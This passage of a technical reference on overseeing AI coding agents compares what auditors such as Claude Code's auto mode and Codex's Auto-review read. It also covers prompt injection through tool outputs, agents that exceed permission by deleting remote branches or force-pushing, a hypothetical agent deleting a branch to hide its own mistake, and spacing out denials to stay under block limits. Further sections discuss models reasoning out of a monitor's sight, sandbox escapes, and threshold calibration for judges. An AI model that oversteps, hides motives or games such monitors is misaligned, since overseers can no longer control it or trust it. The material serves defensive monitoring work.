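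| False claims about running code or being human | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Estimates shifted by a stake | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |

Both outside models scored only a little better than guessing on false claims, although GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on the same task with no special training. Lack of access can't explain their low scores, because the evidence was in the text. The training or the scoring method may have suited these two models badly. The paper doesn't give their scores before training, so it's unclear whether the training helped or hurt them. The control shows that the training data alone don't produce a good judge, but the gap of more than 0.2 probably overstates how much access helps.

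A comparison without any special training avoids this problem. On 400 sycophancy cases, the assistant scored 0.754 when asked a plain follow-up question in the original conversation, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.697. When the assistant read the same exchange as a pasted transcript in a fresh context, it scored 0.608, so having the same weights gave no advantage by itself. The assistant did better in the original conversation, where the activations behind its answer were still available.

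A test of prediction gave a similar pattern. Each judge saw a user's message and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply the assistant would give:

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% |
| Observer | 63% |
| Assistant, asked in the conversation | 58% |
| Assistant's weights in a fresh context | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 48% |
| Outside model trained on the observer's data | 43% |

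The three best judges all had access to the assistant's activations in the conversation itself. The three worst had only the text.

Other research has found less sign of privileged access. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how well models answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a small change to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always predicting "no change", so they counted only the improvement over a simple rule of that kind.

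Even the strongest models made basic mistakes when predicting their own behavior. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence in an arithmetic problem would not change their answers. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a programming task would use at least one function from a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

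Zeng and colleagues then trained models on such questions and had them predict both their own behaviour and each other's. If the models had privileged access to themselves, each should have been the best predictor of its own behaviour. But Qwen3-8B, the stronger model in one pair, predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. When the researchers paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, an advantage in self-prediction did appear on one task. A model's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

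Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from whether the model was questioned inside or outside the original conversation. Zeng and colleagues described the original and altered prompts in a new message and asked the model what it would do. This is close to the fresh-context condition in the sycophancy and prediction tests, where the assistant's weights did no better than an outsider. If the useful information is in the activations from a particular conversation, a model should lose most of its advantage when it only reads a description of that conversation. This explanation is inferred from two studies with different models and tasks, and the exception for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fully fit it. A direct test would be to ask the same models the same questions both inside and outside the original conversation.

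### How a biased judge can also be well informed

These results are compatible with self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to go easy on its own actions. A model can have privileged access to useful information about its own behaviour and still give a misleading answer when asked, because the bias affects how it rates its actions rather than what information it has.

The training results support this explanation. Training the assistant to answer accurately about itself, in its ordinary role, raised its score from 0.776 to 0.877. Moving the answers to a separate observer role, with questions in the third person, raised the score to 0.907. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without a separate role. The exact split is uncertain because the researchers changed the role and the grammatical person together, and the observer also had a short extra round of practice with the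 answer format.

Training the observer also improved the assistant's answers in its ordinary role. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant the follow-up question in that role, it scored 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same assistant. The retrained assistant may have behaved in ways that were easier to judge, but this can't explain much of the gain, because GLM-5.3's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. The untrained assistant probably already had much of the information but had never learned to report it.

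One result of the study looks like self-attribution bias. When asked about their estimates, models were less likely to say that an existing answer was biased than to predict that a future one would be. For example, some questions showed a model its ordinary estimate of the number of spots on all the world's giraffes and asked whether a bet with a donation at stake would shift it. Others showed an estimate made with the bet in place and asked whether the bet had shifted it. The study didn't test for self-attribution bias by name, so the connection is an inference, but a tendency to defend existing answers would produce this pattern.

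Self-assessment may partly avoid the bias because its main question is whether the user's request was harmful. Claude has less reason to be lenient about a user's request than about its own command, though a harsh verdict on a request it has just fulfilled also counts against its own response. The published results don't compare Claude's self-assessments after it complied and after it refused, so they don't show whether the bias affects its verdicts on requests it fulfilled. A separate question can also be useful because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half, though both models are now old.

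This complicates the case for moving a self-check to a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues got their best results from fresh contexts, but they asked about patches and commands whose flaws a capable reader could find in the text. In such cases, a fresh context makes the judge less lenient without removing anything it needs. On sycophancy, where the text had no visible flaw, the fresh context lowered the same model's score from 0.754 to 0.608. Whether a fresh context is better probably depends on whether the evidence is in the text being checked.

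In the branch deletion case, most of the evidence is in the text. A judge that reads the user's message and the command can tell that the user never mentioned the server, without seeing the agent's activations. Access to the agent's internal state would help more in explaining why it chose the remote branches. For instance, it may have guessed that a more drastic cleanup would please the user.

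## Deciding what the auditor may read

A separate auditor reads only what the developer sends it. A coding session contains five kinds of text: the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, the outputs of those tools, the prose that the agent writes for the user, and the agent's hidden reasoning. Any of these can help the auditor judge an action or mislead it. Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices for their coding agents, though both withhold the hidden reasoning.

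### Five kinds of text

The user's messages are the main evidence of what the user has authorised. An auditor that reads only a deletion command can tell that the command will destroy something, but not whether the user wanted that. The messages can mislead an auditor, mostly because they are vague. When Anthropic examined harmful actions that auto mode's classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had inferred more permission than the user's words gave. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite history on the server.

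A coding agent can hand part of its job to a subagent, another agent that it starts and instructs. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the user's own messages are still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it.

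A tool call is a more reliable guide to what the agent is about to do than a description, because the harness will run exactly that text. But a call that looks harmless can still do harm. For example, an agent may write a script to a file and then run the file, so that the second call contains little more than a file name. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the script itself, which it can find in the earlier call that wrote it. This wouldn't help with a script that was in the project before the session began, since its contents would appear only in a tool output, if anywhere.

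Tool outputs supply facts, such as which branches exist and who last changed them, but they also bring in text from strangers. If a file contains a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys, an auditor that reads the file may be misled by it too. Without seeing the file, the auditor can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send any passwords off the computer.

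The agent's visible prose can help the auditor understand what the user says. If the agent asks "Shall I delete these 14 branches from the server?" and the user replies "yes", the reply means little without the question. But the agent also uses this prose to justify its actions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that explains an action is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Even without being dishonest, an agent that has misread the request will describe the deletion as what the user wanted, and an auditor that relies on this description will repeat the mistake.

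Hidden reasoning can contain longer versions of the same excuses. Many researchers want monitors to read it because it can also contain motives that the agent would not mention to the user.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode checks actions in place of the user and has been the default for individual and team subscribers since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

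If the user or their company has written a rule that forbids the agent's tool call or requires a human to approve it, that rule applies before any model judges the call. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those later. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions that users have granted, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because the commands it allows would never reach the classifier.

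The classifier judges most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The harness first strips the transcript down to the user's messages and the part of each tool call that will run, removing the short descriptions that the agent attaches to its calls. The classifier then gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is to block, it reads the same text again and reasons before deciding. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the usual model. If the company's server should have reviewed an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

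After a call runs, a separate probe scans the result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context. An attacker therefore has to get past this scan and then make the agent issue a command that looks authorised from the user's words alone.

Anthropic tried other sets of inputs before settling on this one. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool outputs, it did worse on cases where agents had overstepped. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier for the classifier to follow and gives the agent fewer chances to make its actions look good. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

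Showing the classifier only tool calls probably reduces misses because most of them happen when it mistakes a vague remark for permission, and it no longer sees those remarks. The same restriction probably causes more false alarms because the classifier can't see real permission either, so it can't tell a deletion the user requested from one the agent thought up.

Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison. Its set of real overstepping contains only 52 actions, so changing one verdict shifts the miss rate by about two percentage points. It also describes adding the prose and the tool outputs together, so it is unclear whether one of them caused most of the harm. Another developer would do better to repeat the comparison with their own agent than to copy the result.

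Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out tool outputs deprives the classifier of provenance, the knowledge of where a piece of information came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" on a shared computing cluster, and the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found the job by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have made the name up. The classifier can't tell which, because it doesn't receive the result of the lookup. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for protection against planted instructions. A case from the company's incident log shows that the worry is realistic. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have been someone else's.

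Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier some of the missing facts without giving it the tool outputs. The classifier now receives the current status of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. A check also determines whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent publishes code there. These facts come from the project rather than from the agent's account of it.

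Some evidence suggests that this helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then added the new facts and rules on handling confidential data, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, the figures don't show how much the new facts contributed.

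### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit those in its working folder and run local commands, but can't access the network by default. Within these limits, the agent works without review. When it needs to go beyond them, for example to contact a server, it has to request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer instead of the user.

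Trębacz and colleagues give an example from inside OpenAI, a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions. The agent carried out 9,280 in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives a condensed transcript and the exact action that needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the action and gives a reason.

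| Input | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes, without the agent's descriptions | Relevant ones |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Other facts | File status before some destructive commands; who can see the destination | Whatever the reviewer looks up |

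The Codex reviewer would have less trouble understanding job abc123, because the transcript it reads would normally include the lookup. But it also reads more text that an attacker or the agent could have shaped. Trębacz and colleagues found that it still denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. However, testers who set out to mislead it found ways to get commands approved without the user's consent.

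Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products, but the results don't show which set of inputs is safer. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, against versions from July 2026. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these safeguards, however, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference came from the agents. Auto mode also includes the probe that scans tool outputs, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

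### The branch deletion under both designs

When a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" and the agent lists the remote branches and tries to delete some, the classifier receives the request and both commands, but not the list or the agent's explanation of its choice. The server isn't treated as suspicious, because the classifier trusts the servers the project was already using when the session began. Anthropic says auto mode would still block the deletion, because the request was vague, the action is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. These reasons would apply even if the classifier received the list.

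In Codex, the deletion has to contact the server, so it needs approval under the default settings. If the user has a rule that lets every git command out of the sandbox, though, the reviewer might never see the deletion. The reviewer reads the user's request and the command, and probably the list of branches too. Colleagues' names on the branches would make the deletion look worse, but an update from the agent such as "These branches have had no changes for a year" could make it look better, whether or not the agent checked. The reviewer's written policy is to block destructive actions that risk irreversible damage but allow risky ones that the user has explicitly requested, so it would probably deny this deletion.

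The two designs would differ more if the agent asked first. Suppose it lists 14 remote branches in its prose, asks whether to delete them, and the user says "yes". The Codex reviewer can read both the question and the answer, but Claude Code's classifier, as Anthropic describes it, would receive only the answer. It might block a deletion the user just approved, or accept a bare "yes" as permission for more than the user meant. A user can avoid this by naming the branches in the reply.

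### What happens after a denial

Neither Claude Code nor Codex ends the session when it first blocks an action. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as if it were the result of the tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI similarly instructs Codex not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, to continue only with something materially safer, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. For example, after a blocked branch deletion, the agent could show the user a list of candidate branches, but it should not delete the same branches through the hosting website.

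This makes false alarms much less costly, because a wrongly blocked action usually costs one retry and not the whole session. It also gives an agent that is determined to finish its task several chances to find a version that gets through, with a reason each time for why the last one failed. Both systems therefore count denials:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
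| Other limit | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| What follows | The user approves actions by hand | Codex interrupts the turn |

The original design of auto mode ends the process when no user is present to approve anything. In Codex, a turn is the work the agent does in response to one user message.

The difference between the longer limits matters when an agent mixes blocked requests with harmless ones. If the auditor denied every sixth request, any 50 consecutive reviews would contain at most nine denials, so the agent would never reach the limit in Codex. In Claude Code, it would reach the limit of 20 denials at the 120th review. This denial rate would be unusually high, since the Codex reviewer normally approves about 99% of requests. OpenAI also monitors separately for agents that try to game the reviewer.

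Users can overrule some denials. In Codex, a user can select a recently denied action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer then checks the request again with the user's approval in view, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Claude Code has "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

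### What the reasoning can reveal

Some harmful actions look proper to a reasoning-blind auditor, which can't see the agent's reasoning. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the old branches on the server, and one of them contains evidence of a mistake the agent made earlier. The agent includes that branch in the deletion to hide the mistake. The user's message authorises the deletion and the command looks routine, so the auditor has no grounds to block it. If the agent wrote its motive into its hidden reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch the attempt.

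Both companies accept this limit. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could submit innocent-looking requests, or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They also recommend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the model's written reasoning. But Anthropic also notes that an agent that conceals its motives can still trigger a rule about its actions.

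Reading the agent's reasoning helps less with the mistakes that auto mode mainly targets. An agent that oversteps out of eagerness has no hostile plan to reveal. It would sincerely explain why the remote branches seemed old, and this might persuade the auditor to allow the deletion. A developer can avoid this by withholding the reasoning from the auditor and giving it to a second monitor. That monitor can raise an alarm but can't approve anything, so persuasive reasoning can't reverse the auditor's decision to block an action.

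Reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that could read only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically more revealing. Monitors could usually, but not always, tell what leading models were doing. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations had recommended this kind of monitoring in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it might not last. They asked developers to consider how their decisions, including how they train models, affect whether models can be monitored this way.

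### How much the reasoning still reveals

A monitor can miss a model's thinking if the model thinks without writing it down, or if it writes its reasoning but leaves out the part that matters. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models better at each of these.

Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately before further training. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

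This is less encouraging than what OpenAI reported in March 2026, when it found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that their control declined with more post-training (the training done after the base model is built). The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control suggests that developers shouldn't rely on this decline.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. This link is especially awkward because predicting text more accurately is a central aim of training a base model. The problem has already come up with a released model, OpenAI's Astra. Safety researchers said in September that it seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to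 think without showing its work*).

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's summary of the main results, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models solve harder problems without showing their work. They are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over very long stretches of text. In OpenAI's tests, agents also write noticeably less reasoning when they know that a monitor is present.

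The trend also affects auditors that don't read a model's reasoning. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that read only their actions. The monitor still caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These tests measured what models could do when asked, with some safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would try to escape.

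UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Suspicious reasoning remains a good reason for a developer to stop an agent, but innocent-looking reasoning is a weaker reason to trust one than it was with earlier models. Developers should test this again with each new agent model.

### Why a self-check cannot be reasoning-blind

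A developer can't choose what the model reads during a self-check that shares the agent's context. When the agent rates itself in the same turn, its reasoning is always in that context. Even if the system removes the hidden reasoning before a follow-up question, the context still contains the agent's explanations and every tool output it has read, and telling the model to ignore them doesn't remove them. An instruction planted in a file can therefore mislead the agent and then its self-check.

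The developer can keep the material out only by running the check in a fresh context, but then loses the savings in computation and any privileged access.

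## Setting the threshold and keeping it right

Whatever a judge reads, its output has to become a decision to run or block an action, such as a command that deletes branches. Even a good judge may let most harmful actions through or constantly interrupt users if its threshold is badly placed, and a threshold that works at launch can stop working when the agent's tasks change.

### Getting a score

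An activation probe directly produces a score that can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so the developer can move the threshold in very small steps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models.

A language model that answers "yes" or "no" also computes a number that can serve as a score. Before it picks a word, the model gives each candidate word a raw value called a logit. If z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two answers, the probability of "yes" is

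P(yes) = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Suppose a developer asks a judge whether the branch deletion is dangerous, and the logits are 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no". P(yes) is then about 12%. The judge will output "no", but if the developer can read the probability, they could set the threshold at 10% and block the command.

Companies that rent out models often hide these probabilities. A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but stated percentages are coarse. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Stated confidence ranked the cases well once the researchers had converted it into a probability of "yes" (95% confidence in "no" became a 5% chance of "yes"). But the models used so few different numbers that an operator had only 1 to 13 usable thresholds,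 depending on the model and the questions.

Suppose a judge gives only risks of 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%. Every threshold from 10% up to just below 90% has the same effect. Moving it from 10% to 9% flags every command in the 10% group, and the developer can't flag only the riskier half. Recalibration can change the risk assigned to that group, but it can't split the group.

Sun and colleagues got finer scores by asking each question ten times, either in different words or as ten narrower questions, and training a small model to combine the answers. This gave up to 282 usable thresholds but took ten times as many calls. It could also make the ranking better or worse. On one set of questions, rephrasing raised Llama 3.1 8B's ranking score (a measure related to AUROC) from 0.80 to 0.95. On another, the narrower questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.95 to 0.67. If a company reveals token probabilities,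 they give a finer score with only one call. The observer trained for introspective oversight also did better when researchers read its token probabilities than when it stated a percentage.

A yes-or-no verdict without a score is the hardest output to tune. Anthropic made the yes-or-no first stage of Claude Code's auto mode stricter by ending its prompt with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Such an instruction moves a hidden cut-off by an unknown amount, so the developer has to rerun the tests after every edit. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts for the Gemini models they used as judges. Some prompts gave fewer false alarms and others fewer misses, but none beat the original on both. Rewording the prompt had much the same effect as moving a threshold, but with less control.

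Some companies' interfaces offer a more precise method. They let a customer add a constant to the logit of a chosen word, a setting called logit bias. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how to turn this into a threshold. To make a judge answer "yes" whenever P(yes) is at least t, the developer adds

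b = ln((1 − t) ÷ t)

to the logit for "yes". For a threshold of 10%, b is about 2.2. In the branch example this raises the logit for "yes" from 1 to 3.2, which is above the 3 for "no", so the verdict changes to "yes". The method requires that the model can give only the two answers and always picks the one with the higher logit.

### What auto mode's error rates add up to

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode at launch, both for the quick first stage alone and for the two stages together:

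| | False positive rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real cases of overstepping | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

What these rates mean for a user depends on how common dangerous actions are, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the miss rate for real overstepping applies to them:

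| | False alarms | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 848 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 2% |
| Both stages | 40 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 29% |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, about seven in ten blocks are mistakes, because there are 499 harmless actions for every dangerous one. The share of correct blocks would fall to 4% if only 2 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, and rise to 81% if 200 were. The classifier is equally good in all three cases, so a developer who tracks only this share could conclude that the classifier has got worse when the agent has become safer.

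The 17% is also a rough figure. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of about 9% to 30%, so the pipeline might miss anywhere from 2 to 6 of the 20 dangerous actions in the example. Measuring a rate like this to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 220 cases. The false positive rate, about 0.3% to 0.5%, is much better established because harmless tool calls are easy to collect.

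The first stage's 6.6% miss rate isn't a whole number of cases out of 52 (3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%). It may be an average over several runs, though Anthropic doesn't explain it. The choice of cases adds further uncertainty, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch as well.

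### Putting a price on each mistake

In the example above, the second stage removes about 808 false alarms and adds about 2.1 misses, or roughly 390 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. It is worth having if a miss does less harm than 390 false alarms. A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, so 390 of them are a nuisance spread over many sessions. Avoiding them may justify the loss of a branch that a colleague can restore from a copy, but not damage to a customer database. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The break-even point also depends on the assumed number of dangerous actions. If 2 in 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, the second stage would avoid about 3,900 false alarms per extra miss.

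If a judge's score is a trustworthy probability p that the action is harmful, the best threshold follows directly from the two costs. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A judge that answers only "yes" or "no" switches between them at 50%, which would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad. This helps explain why such a judge needs an instruction to lean towards blocking.

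Most scores aren't trustworthy probabilities. A judge that says 30% may be right about such cases 5% of the time. The developer can then work from measured error rates and choose the threshold that minimises

r × (miss rate) × C_miss + (1 − r) × (false positive rate) × C_false

where r is the share of actions that are harmful. In the invented example near the start of this reference, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 prevented three misses and caused 147 more false alarms, or 49 for each miss prevented. The lower threshold is better if a miss costs more than 49 false alarms.

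Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds in much this way. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, they also have to reflect how rare attacks are. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts has ten times the weight of the miss rate, but if 20 prompts in 10,000 were attacks, one missed attack would count as much as about 50 false alarms. If attacks were rarer, the same weights would make each miss count even more relative to a false alarm.

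The choice of weights makes a large difference. An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the probe design that the researchers used for most of their experiments had a false positive rate of 0.21% on ordinary short prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, the false positive rate was 0.7% and the miss rate was 8.6%.

### Cheap judges first

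Auto mode's two stages form a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive judge. Kramár and colleagues define a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

| Probe's score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| s ≤ τ₁ | Harmless |
| τ₁ < s < τ₂ | The language model decides |
| s ≥ τ₂ | Harmful |

If the probe defers a share d of the cases, the average cost of a verdict is

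cost of the probe + d × cost of the language model

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. On the weighted error measure, the main probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. When the probe deferred some cases to Flash, the error was slightly lower than Flash's alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. These differences in error are small compared with the uncertainty, so the saving is more certain than any difference in accuracy. The paper's main text gives the share of cases deferred as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same pair of thresholds. The combined cost fits 3% better, unless the deferred prompts were shorter than average.

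Sending more cases to the language model eventually made the cascade less accurate, because the probe was sometimes right where the language model was wrong. To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every labelled example to the language model. They then move examples back to the probe from both ends of its score range, classifying the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as harmful. At each step, they choose the move that adds the least error per language-model call avoided. The search is quick to compute because the two thresholds affect different examples.

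Auto mode's cascade has only the lower threshold. Its first stage can clear an action but can't block one by itself, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover a dangerous action that the first stage has cleared. The published rates show how much each stage loses. If the second stage clears a share x of the dangerous actions that reach it, then

17% = 6.6% + 93.4% × x

which makes x about 11%. The second stage also clears about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it. More of the misses therefore seem to come from the careful second stage than from the quick first one, although with only 52 cases the split is uncertain.

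The cost formula also shows which stage is worth making cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small model read everything and passed about 10% of it to a model that cost three times as much to run. If the larger model's cost is set to 1, the total was 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43. The small model accounted for 77% of that total, so even eliminating the larger model's cost would have saved less than a quarter.

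Anthropic therefore replaced the small model with a probe on the chat model's own activations, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. That agrees with the reported costs:

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
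| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last system, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's logit (55%) and the larger model's logit (45%). Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, which probably explains why keeping the probe's score in the sum helps.

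### Fixing the false positive rate in advance

It's often hard to estimate the harm a miss would cause, so a developer can instead decide how many false alarms users will tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. Cunningham and colleagues mostly calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. With 10,000 conversations, that puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. This method requires no harmful examples, and it lets the developer compare the miss rates of several judges at the same false positive rate.

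The rate in use can differ from the rate on a test set. The single classifier in the table refused 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.038% of production traffic. Anthropic measured the final system in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Over a month, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. This doesn't show which flags were correct, but when harm is rare, the share flagged is a good upper limit on the false positive rate.

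A threshold based on a small sample may also be off by luck. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that allows for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to turn a judge's scores into alarms. If the developer has n harmless examples and wants a false positive rate of at most ε, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

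where k is the number of harmless examples above the threshold. (The paper uses scores for safety instead of risk, so its version runs the other way.) The extra 1 treats the next harmless action as if it were going to be a false alarm. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. With 19 it may flag none, and with fewer than 19 no threshold qualifies.

This limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one set, which may be unlucky. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence and needs more examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number:

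n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest of n harmless scores. The false positive rate will exceed 5% if all n scores fall outside the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95^n. That probability drops below 5% at n = 59. At the same 95% confidence, a limit of 1% requires 299 examples and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

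If you try many thresholds and keep the best one, it may have done well only by chance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a 2026 paper on deciding which of a model's outputs to release, avoids this by testing thresholds in a fixed order. Testing starts with the strictest threshold, moves towards more lenient ones and stops at the first that fails.

These methods limit false alarms, but they can't make a weak judge catch more harm. Schirmer and colleagues had Mistral 7B solve mathematics problems, then they set thresholds on two scores. One came from a separate model trained to check each step, and the other was the probability that Mistral had assigned to its own words. At a false positive rate of about 30%, the separate checker caught over 90% of the wrong solutions and Mistral's own probabilities caught about half. The second score takes almost no extra computation,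 but it measures only how sure the model was of its wording, so we can't infer much from this result about a self-check that asks the model to assess its work.

### One action or a whole session

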